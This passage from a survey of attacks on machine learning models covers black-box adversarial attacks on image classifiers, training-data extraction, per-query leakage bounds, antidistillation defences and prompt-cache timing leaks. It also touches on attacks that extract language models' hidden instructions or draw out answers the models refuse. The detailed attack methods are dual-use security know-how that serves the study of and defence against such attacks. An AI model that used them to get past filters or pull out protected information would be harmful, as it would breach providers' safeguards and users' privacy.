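Cooper (2026) disputes the 85–90% figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objecting that it counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 generated texts for each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a marsh, a capable model may write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without remembering the book. Cooper adds that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* in a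 control experiment that the original paper presented as showing almost no extraction.

Cooper also criticized the paper for not reporting how long the matches were. A version that does largely supports the objection. In the main experiment, the matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but 77% of that coverage came from runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% came from runs of more than 50 words, or less than 3% of an average book. That version also includes comparisons with unrelated books, which help estimate chance matches but don't measure how much a summary of the right book gives away.

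Some of the results hold up despite the criticism. For GPT-4o, long runs of matching text covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, and the longest single passage in the study exceeded 460 words. Neither coincidence nor a summary could plausibly explain these results.

### How much the architecture matters

Carlini and colleagues attacked several standard image classifiers trained by another developer and found that the architecture had only a small effect on the attack's success. The attacker doesn't need to know the architecture. When Carlini and colleagues attacked one network using comparison models of a different design, the share of training-set members they found fell from 5% to 4%. *ML-Leaks* (2018) had already dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the target's architecture.

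Size and training length made more difference. Within each family of image models, larger ones leaked more. Hayes and colleagues saw the same with language models when they kept the amount of training data fixed, but not when the data grew along with the model. Repeating the data also increased leakage. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, which amounted to the same number of tokens. For a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

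Duplicates in the data have a similar effect, since a model trains ten times on a passage that appears ten times. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research linking extraction to duplication and model size. In their own experiments, books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage, probably because the web contains more copies and quotations of popular books.

They also found that models from three companies tended to score high on the same books and low on the same books, with a correlation of at least 0.90. They attribute this to shared training data, which is plausible. But predictable prose or a revealing summary would also raise all three scores, so the correlation may partly reflect the flaws that Cooper describes.

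A comparison within one architecture is more informative. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model and in a version trained to follow instructions. By Liu and colleagues' measure, coverage was 92% for the base model, which produced passages of up to 2,680 words. Coverage for the instruction-trained version was between 10.5% and 24.5%, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after further training. Most of the memorized text had evidently stayed in the parameters while the model was refusing to produce it.

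The image models in these experiments were all convolutional networks and the language models were all transformers, so none of the experiments compares radically different designs. A new architecture might memorize less from the same data, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to change the training procedure, for example by using differential privacy.

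## Finding inputs that the model gets wrong

Repeated querying has defeated the safety filters of language models, but most published tests of evasion attacks use image classifiers.

Researchers normally limit how much the attacker may change the image. A colour image has three brightness values per pixel, each between 0 and 255. One common rule limits the change in each value to a fixed share of that range, so a limit of 0.05 allows a change of about 13. Another rule limits the overall distance between the original and changed images, measured as in randomized smoothing, and so allows large changes to a few pixels. An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, which is harder to get.

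### Searching with scores

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" with a score of 0.93, and an attacker wants to lower that score until another label overtakes it. Someone with the parameters could calculate the gradient, which here is a list of how fast the score changes with each brightness value, and adjust all the values accordingly. An attacker who can only query the model could measure the gradient by sending the original image, then one copy for each value with only that value slightly raised. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this takes 150,529 queries. The gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to measure it again after every small step.

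*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that saves queries by changing all the pixel values at once. It queries the model twice for each pattern of random noise, once with the pattern added to the image and once with it subtracted from the original. The difference between the two scores shows how fast the score changes in that direction. Multiplying each pattern by its rate of change and averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient.

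For example, an image might have only two values, with a score that rises at a rate of 3 as the first increases and falls at a rate of 1 as the second increases. Along the pattern (1, 1), the score changes at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, and along (1, −1), it changes at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4. Multiplying each pattern by its rate gives (2, 2) and (4, −4), which average to (3, −1), the correct gradient.

This saves no queries when there are only two values, but on a large image the attacker can use far fewer patterns than there are values. With 50 patterns, which take 100 queries, the estimate is poor, and a step along it typically lowers the score by about 1/55 as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the estimate takes about 1/1,500 as many queries as finding the true gradient, so the attacker makes about 27 times as much progress per query, provided the score changes at a steady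 rate near the image.

Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 0.05 per value.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All the scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Earlier targeted attacks had needed millions of queries even when the attacker could see all the scores. One commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $28 with all the scores and about $6,500 with only labels.

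An attacker can also do without the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, which makes random changes and keeps only those that help. The attack first covers the image with faint vertical stripes. It then picks a random square, shifts the colours inside it up or down as far as the limit allows, and sends the image to the model. If the correct label's lead over the next label has shrunk, it keeps the change. It repeats this with smaller squares as the search goes on.

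They ran untargeted attacks on three convolutional networks, again with a limit of 0.05, and allowed 10,000 queries per image.

| Network | Attacks that failed | Average queries when successful | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of one query means the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. Squares work well because a convolutional network applies its filters to small square patches of the image, so a solid square affects its first layer more than scattered pixels do. When the researchers scattered the changed pixels at random, the average number of queries needed to fool ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339.

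*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers, still describes the Square Attack as very powerful and as needing only a few dozen queries. Researchers are also trying to learn more from each of the model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes an attack that uses two neural networks to guide the search and updates them a total of 160 times per query, which shifts work from the target to the attacker's own computer.

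### Searching with labels only

An attacker who sees only the model's labels learns little from a small change to the original image, because the label usually stays the same. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) therefore started from an image that the classifier already got wrong, such as random noise, and gradually moved it towards the original.

Their Boundary Attack first makes a random sideways move, which keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a small step towards the original. It undoes any move that brings back the correct label. The image therefore moves along the boundary between wrong and right labels and looks more and more like the original. The attack also adjusts the size of its sideways moves so that about half of them keep the label wrong, which indicates that the boundary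 is nearly flat at that scale.

On ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to finish each image, although the change to the image became almost invisible much earlier. The final changes were about as small as those found by leading attacks that used the network's parameters.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a faster method that estimates the direction of the boundary. From a point on the boundary, the attacker sends a batch of slightly altered copies, 100 in the first round, and notes which ones the classifier still gets wrong. The attacker averages the successful alterations and subtracts the unsuccessful ones to get a direction that leads away from the correct label, then moves the image that way. Repeated halving along the line back to the original image, as in the label-only attack on the small classifier, then finds a boundary point closer to the original.

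The table shows the median distance between the original and altered images in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50. The figures in parentheses are that distance spread evenly over all the brightness values, in steps out of 255.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 (24 steps) | 9.75 (6 steps) |
| 5,000 | 31.95 (21 steps) | 2.30 (1.5 steps) |
| 20,000 | 2.71 (1.8 steps) | 0.84 (0.6 steps) |

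Targeted attacks were much less efficient. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95, or about seven steps per value. Both methods also send thousands of near-copies of one image, which defences such as Blacklight are designed to detect.

### Searching on a substitute

An attacker with a substitute model can do most or all of the search offline. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes training the substitute on made-up inputs. A network hosted by MetaMind then misclassified 84.24% of the images altered to fool the substitute. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries that returned only labels were enough to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of altered inputs. The researchers had created the target models in their own accounts.

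Those 800 queries are enough for any number of images, whereas HopSkipJump may need thousands of new queries for each image.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* also tested substitutes of a different type from the target. A neural network or a logistic model could substitute for a neural network, a logistic model, a support vector machine, a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier. These types have little in common internally. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, just compares an input with stored examples.

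Brendel and colleagues pointed out that substitutes trained on made-up inputs had worked for simple images such as handwritten digits, but nobody had shown they worked for more varied photographs. For photographs, attackers can use networks that others have trained on public data. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) combined several such substitutes with queries to the target. The attack needed up to 1,000 times fewer queries than attacks that estimate the gradient from queries alone, and it succeeded about as often.

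Substitute models can also guide a label-only search. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) reports about five times the success rate of comparable attacks when the attacker has only 100 or 250 queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) continues this work.

### Tests across architectures

*HopSkipJumpAttack* compared two convolutional networks, a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, trained on the same small photographs. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the median distance was 0.56 for the ResNet and 0.48 for the DenseNet. On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with 0.20 for the ResNet and 0.25 for the DenseNet. The paper concludes that a model's structure has little influence if the data and training method stay the same.

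The differences were larger between the ImageNet networks, but no design was consistently harder to fool. VGG-16 was the easiest to fool with the Square Attack. Yet when Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, fooling the closely related VGG-19 took changes about twice as large as fooling Inception v3.

Training can make much more difference. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, allowing attacks to change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255. LGV, an attack that relies entirely on a substitute, fooled the ordinary network on 90% of images and the adversarially trained one on 3%. The success rate of TREMBA, which combines substitutes with queries, fell from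 90% to 4%.

They then attacked larger networks, including ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, and Swin, a transformer. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded. Developers had adversarially trained all seven networks and used a longer and more elaborate procedure for the last four.

| Network | Full access (AutoAttack) | Scores (Square Attack) | Labels (SignFlip) | Substitute (LGV) |
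|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Swin-B | 27.1 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and Swin-B, a transformer, are the most informative pair to compare because they are almost the same size and had the same kind of training. They were about equally hard to fool. The gap between the ResNets and the other four networks is harder to interpret because they differ in size, design and training.

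More queries gave attackers little help against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the query budget for two attacks that combine substitutes with queries, one gained about five percentage points and the other less than one. An attack can't succeed, however many queries it makes, if the model correctly labels every image within the limit. Even AutoAttack, which uses the model's parameters, fooled Swin-L on only 26% of images, so many of the others may have no misclassified version that close. Raising the limit to 16 steps narrowed the gap between the ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets, but most attacks still usually failed against the adversarially trained one. The researchers also chose the limit themselves, and someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter might not mind visible changes.

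The protection from adversarial training can also depend heavily on the kind of change it covers. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a well-known digit classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel value. Within that limit, the classifier still labelled 88.25% of images correctly after repeated runs of the Square Attack. The best attack with full access to the model reduced accuracy to 88.13%, so keeping the parameters secret would have made almost no difference. When they instead limited the overall distance between the original and altered images to 2.5, the Square Attack reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

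Some other defences only make the gradient useless to an attacker who calculates it from the parameters. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's scores in a way that flattens its own, cut the success of some gradient attacks from almost 100% to 0.5%. *HopSkipJumpAttack* tested a label-only attack, which doesn't calculate a gradient from the parameters, on a digit classifier with this defence. The attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, changing each value by at most 0.3.

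An attack's success also depends on whether the substitute was trained like the target. BASES, another attack that uses several substitutes, fooled the adversarially trained Swin-L on 1.26% of images when all its substitutes had ordinary training. Adding adversarially trained substitutes raised this to 12.55%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, adding them lowered success rates by an average of 35 percentage points across the attacks tested. Publishing a robust model may therefore help attackers fool other robust models.

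### Attacks on cloud services

Most of these experiments attacked a model on the researchers' own computer. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, argue that such tests have made attacks look more effective than they are against a cloud service. They presented the paper at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They find three mistakes in several well-known attacks, including the Square Attack, and in newer ones such as *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*.

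One mistake is to add the change after the image is encoded. Customers usually send photographs as JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include part of the attacker's change.

Researchers also often add the change after shrinking the image to the network's input size. An outsider may not know that size and has to alter the full photograph. A photograph of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels has about 3.8 million brightness values, 25 times as many as the shrunken version. Many of those values may have no effect on the answer. Bilinear interpolation, a common method of shrinking, calculates each new pixel from at most four old ones. If the service shrinks the photograph fivefold in each direction, there are 25 old pixels for every new one, so at least 21 of every 25 make no difference. An attack that estimates the gradient will get zero for those pixels.

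The last mistake is to send impossible pixel values. A program on a researcher's computer may accept a brightness below 0 or above 255, but an image service won't. Wu and colleagues say that one attack, Bandits, got part of its reported success this way.

They attribute these mistakes mainly to how slow and expensive it is to test on real services. Attacking 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each takes a million queries, which would cost about $1,000. A local model can answer over 100 queries a second, so it would finish them in less than three hours. A cloud service takes half a second to two seconds per answer, so sending the queries one at a time would take 6 to 23 days. An attacker could shorten this by working on many images at once.

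Wu and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing each attack to change a pixel value by at most 0.05 and to make at most 1,000 queries per image. The Square Attack and Bandits succeeded much less often when they had to alter the image before it was encoded and shrunk. SimBA, a simpler attack, succeeded on only about 5% of images in either setting.

However, the cloud service they describe is DeepAPI, which they built themselves to run standard image classifiers. They don't name a commercial service as a target. The experiment shows that encoding and shrinking hinder these attacks, but it doesn't measure how well any company's service resists them.

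An attacker may also be able to adapt to preprocessing. Djilani and colleagues cite research in which preprocessing made attacks about seven times less effective when the attacker ignored it, but attacks designed to account for it overcame the problem easily. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate these attacks, also warns that researchers often overlook differences in their assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do.

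Several researchers have attacked commercial services directly. Ilyas and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some of its labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* reports success against the same service in about 400 queries. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports success rates approaching 100% for some attacks on image detectors on major cloud platforms.

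Brendel and colleagues found it harder to mislead two models from the company Clarifai that recognized brands and celebrities. They succeeded using only the names the models returned, but most images needed far larger changes than those for VGG-19. The changes were typically about 3% to 10% of the brightness range and left slightly visible noise in some pictures.

These commercial tests all date from 2019 or earlier, and the providers have probably replaced the models since. Some of the tests were also small, and a few successful images show that an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

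## Whether revealing less in each answer helps

Hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries needed by over 200 for Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack on an image classifier, but by only about eight for the attack on the small logistic classifier. One can use information theory to calculate the fewest queries an attacker could need, given how much each answer reveals.

### Leakage per query

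If a secret T has K equally likely values, an attacker who knows nothing else about it faces log₂ K bits of uncertainty, written H(T). An answer Z removes some of that uncertainty. The leakage per query is the average amount it removes, also known as the mutual information between Z and T:

I(Z; T) = H(T) − H(T | Z).

H(T | Z) is the average uncertainty left after the attacker has seen the answer. Suppose an attacker thinks Anna's record is as likely as not to be in the training data, and receives an answer that is right 90% of the time. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the answer leaks 0.53 bits.

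A standard result called Fano's inequality turns leakage into a minimum number of queries. Suppose that after N queries the attacker names one of the K secrets and is wrong with probability at most ε. Someone who knew the secret could remove the remaining uncertainty by telling the attacker whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit, and naming the right secret if it wasn't. That second message takes at most log₂ K bits, and the attacker needs it with probability at most ε. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K. It started at log₂ K, so the answers must have revealed at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits. If no answer reveals more than I bits, then

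N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

For example, a hidden text of 100 random words from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains 100 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 1,561 bits. The table shows the minimum for an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of error.

| Form of the answer | Most that one answer can reveal | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 1,404 |
| Probability rounded to two decimals | 6.7 bits | 211 |
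| 64-bit number | 64 bits | 22 |
| 100 words of text | 1,561 bits | 1 |

The last row usually applies to chatbots. An attacker who gets a chatbot to repeat its hidden instructions can see all of them in one reply. A provider could limit replies to a few words, but the product would then lose most of its value.

Attackers may need far more queries than the minimum. A four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, so the formula gives a minimum of 11 yes-or-no answers, but a thief who can only try PINs needs about 9,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The first attempt reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly "no". When only two candidates remain, an attempt reveals a full bit. The formula's I must therefore be the largest leakage possible after any history of queries, and a figure based on the first query alone can be too low for an adaptive attack.

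The formula also leaves out the computing time an attack needs, which protects the key of a pseudorandom function. For model extraction, Zhao and colleagues write that current theory can't adequately quantify how much attackers can copy under different constraints.

### Measurements on seven language models

*Bits Leaked per Query*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Kaneko and Baldwin, compared leakage with the number of queries that real attacks needed across seven language models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama and OLMo models. The attacks aimed to recover a developer's hidden instructions, get harmful answers that the model should refuse, or recover articles that the researchers had tried to make the model forget.

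An attacker who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries. Adding scores reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the reasoning trace reduced it to a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to earlier answers, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Attacks that only reworded the same requests showed no such pattern because they did not use the extra information.

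These figures are rough. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated leakage with a trained neural network, and they measured how much a reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, not how much it revealed of a hidden text. They also got the "traces" of GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models by asking them to think step by step. Any customer can do that, so a provider couldn't withhold such a trace without removing part of the answer.

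The paper also claims a simpler minimum of log₂(1/ε)/I queries, even for a yes-or-no secret. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, suggests that providers could use this formula to decide how much to reveal under a given rate limit. But the formula can't be right in general. If the secret is one bit and the model returns it without error, I is 1 and a single query reveals the secret, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for an error rate of 1%.

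Revealing less in each answer can fail even when the answers are noisy. If each answer is independently right 90% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong only 0.9% of the time. The formula gives 13 queries for an error rate of 1%, although five are enough here.

The proof doesn't establish the claimed minimum, because for a one-bit secret Fano's inequality gives a minimum of only (1 − h(ε))/I queries, where h(ε) is the uncertainty left by a guess that is wrong with probability ε. With a leakage of 0.01 bits per query and an error rate of 1%, the valid minimum is 92 queries and the claimed one is 665. A provider that relied on the claim and allowed each customer 500 queries might allow enough for a successful attack.

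The general Fano bound is still valid, and so is the conclusion that halving the maximum leakage doubles the minimum number of queries. The simpler formula is true but weak for a long secret. For the 100-word text, it gives a minimum of four yes-or-no answers, while the Fano bound gives 1,404. The measured query counts don't depend on the proof.

### Withholding scores

Rounding scores makes it harder to recover a ReLU network's weights but does little to protect a model as simple as the logistic classifier. Returning only labels protects more, but an attacker can often approximate the score from many labels.

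Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, did this by measuring how much they had to alter an image before its label changed. In a logistic classifier, an input's distance from the boundary is proportional to its score before the logistic function. The classifier from the opening section gives a score of 2 at the point (1, 0), which lies 2/√10, or 0.63, from the boundary. This holds loosely for neural networks, and their training images tend to lie further from the boundary than new ones. The label-only attack matched the best score-based attack in their tests with about 2,500 queries per image, which cost about 25 cents at the time.

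They also tested MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to the scores without changing the top label. In the table, 50% is the accuracy of random guessing. Under the simple rule, a record is classed as a non-member if the model labels it wrongly. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record.

| Data | Simple rule | Scores, no defence | Scores, with MemGuard | Labels only, with or without MemGuard |
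|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital records) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location (places visited) | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (census records) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard appeared to work perfectly against an attack that relied on the scores, but even the simple rule did better. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend comparing score-based attacks with this rule. If the attack does worse, the defence has probably disguised the scores but left the evidence in the labels.

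However, the models in these tests had small training sets and had overfitted, which makes membership easier to detect. The figures are also only averages. *OSLO* (2024), a later paper on label-only attacks, notes that existing attacks of this kind typically need many queries and find few members at low false-positive rates. Withholding scores may therefore protect people better than the table suggests. It also makes query limits more useful, since the likelihood-ratio attack, which uses scores, could work with a single query.

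If a system returns only a label, honest customers can't tell a confident answer from a doubtful one. A bank might block payments with a fraud score of 0.99 and have staff check those with a score of 0.55, but it can't separate the two if both come back as "fraud". Developers also use word probabilities to diagnose faults in their software. After researchers extracted a language model's last layer in 2024, OpenAI and Google introduced narrower restrictions that left some of these uses intact.

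Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced membership inference. Both made the model less accurate. When they weakened the private training enough to match an undefended model's accuracy, ε rose above 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. Private training reduced accuracy much less when they started from a model already trained on other data.

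### Noise and averaging

A provider can also add random noise to each score, but an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. If the noise is independent each time, with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of σ/√n. A standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 after 100 answers and to 0.001 after 10,000.

An honest customer usually asks only once and gets an answer with the full noise. Suppose a bank blocks payments that score above 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bank would let through 16% of payments with a true score of 0.6. The noise therefore does more harm to customers than to a patient attacker, unless the provider also limits queries.

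The provider could calculate the noise from the input and a secret key, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer. The attacker could then average over slightly different inputs, whose true scores are almost equal. If the provider gave similar inputs similar noise, this would fail too, but the noise would be a lasting error in the model that customers couldn't average away either.

A language model's random choice of words is also a kind of noise. When scores weren't available, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated them by sampling the model's answers repeatedly. If a model chooses a word 30% of the time, 1,000 answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Hiding word probabilities therefore forces an attacker to make more queries, but the probabilities can still be estimated from the answers.

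Reducing the randomness of a model's answers leaves less to sample. When Kaneko and Baldwin lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, leakage fell and attacks took more queries on all three tasks. According to MBZUAI, lowering the temperature also makes the text more repetitive and sometimes dull.

### Answers altered to spoil training

A provider can also choose changes that mislead a student model, instead of adding noise that makes answers less precise in every direction. *FDINet* (2023), a paper on protecting models from extraction, cites an early method for classifiers called *Prediction Poisoning* (2020), which changes the scores so that training on them pushes a copy in the wrong direction. For instance, a service might label a photograph "dog" but score "car" above "wolf", which would teach a copy that dogs look like cars. Customers who use the scores get the same false information.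 If the top label stays the same, an attacker can discard the scores and train on the labels.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, applied a similar idea to the text of reasoning traces. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the attacker's student. It also keeps a second copy, slightly altered to make it worse at the task. Before the main model writes each token, the method compares the probabilities the two copies give to every candidate. Tokens that the worse copy favours are likely to harm a student that trains on them, so the method makes them more likely:

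new probability ∝ p × e^(λΔ).

Here p is the main model's probability at a temperature of 1, Δ is the estimated harm to the student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. A token with a probability of 0.0001 would stay very rare, which keeps the text plausible.

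In one comparison, Savani and colleagues altered the traces until a student did worse after training on them than before. The main model still answered 70% of the questions correctly. Raising the temperature instead had the same effect on students only when the main model's accuracy fell to 20%. The method also requires two extra calculations with the small model for every token.

The test stopped when the student had finished training on the traces, but developers usually continue with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added that stage. They set the defence to three strengths, which reduced the main model's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower settings, the students did worse at first but almost caught up with the student of an undefended model after reinforcement learning.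 They also did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting caused lasting damage, and at that setting the main model was a very bad teacher. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

Reinforcement learning can improve an unreliable student because it needs only occasional successes. If a student solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one correct solution, which training can then make more likely. A trace that leaves the student unreliable may therefore still teach it enough for reinforcement learning to start improving it.

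The same experiments cast doubt on the usual practice of replacing traces with summaries. Javaheri and colleagues trained small students on approximate reasoning rebuilt from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the full traces. The students had at most three billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not apply to a large company training a leading model. But it suggests that protecting the full trace, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, may hinder distillers less than the drop in extracted reasoning implies.

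Newer methods try to damage the answers less. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites a trace after the model has finished, so the final answer can't get worse. It reports success against students of up to 32 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each trace to keep the rest coherent. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a defence against a student trained further with reinforcement learning, so early reports of success may be too optimistic.

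Altered traces also make it harder for customers to check how a model reached its answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling could make a model switch languages while reasoning about an English question, even when the final answer was correct. A provider could limit this harm by altering answers only for suspected distillers, as the US agencies advise.

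### Leaks through response time

A provider that reveals less in each answer may still leak information through response times. According to MBZUAI's article, Kaneko and Baldwin's measure doesn't capture response times or caching, which stores earlier work for reuse.

Language model services often use prompt caching, which saves computation by storing some of the intermediate calculations from each prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the system reuses those calculations and starts its reply sooner. When all customers share one cache, a reply that starts quickly can show that someone else recently sent a prompt with that beginning.

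In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent long prompts made of random letters, then sent other prompts that shared the first 95% of the text and compared their response times with those of entirely new prompts. Their statistical test had a one-in-100-million chance of a false alarm when there was no caching. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them unconnected customers shared the cache.

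An attacker could use this to check a guess about someone else's prompt, but reading an unknown prompt would be much harder. The attacker would have to guess it token by token, and one wrong token would prevent a match with anything after it. Network delays also make each measurement unreliable. Averaging repeated measurements doesn't easily solve this, because the attacker's first query may put the text in the cache, and a fast reply after that wouldn't show whether another customer had sent it. Gu and colleagues couldn't carry out a practical attack, though they thought one might be easier if most of the prompt followed a known template.

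The timing also revealed something about the architecture of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that converts text into a list of numbers that software can use for searching. The audit showed that OpenAI's system could reuse calculations for the beginning of a text even when the ending changed. In a transformer, this works only if the calculations for each token ignore the tokens that come after it. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model was a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not made public.

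Giving each customer a separate cache prevents leaks between customers and should keep most of the speed gain, since different people rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. It doesn't hide the architecture, because a customer can still time their own repeated prompts. To hide it, the provider must turn caching off or delay fast replies until they take as long as slow ones. Customers then lose the faster replies, but with a delay the provider still saves computation. After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations.
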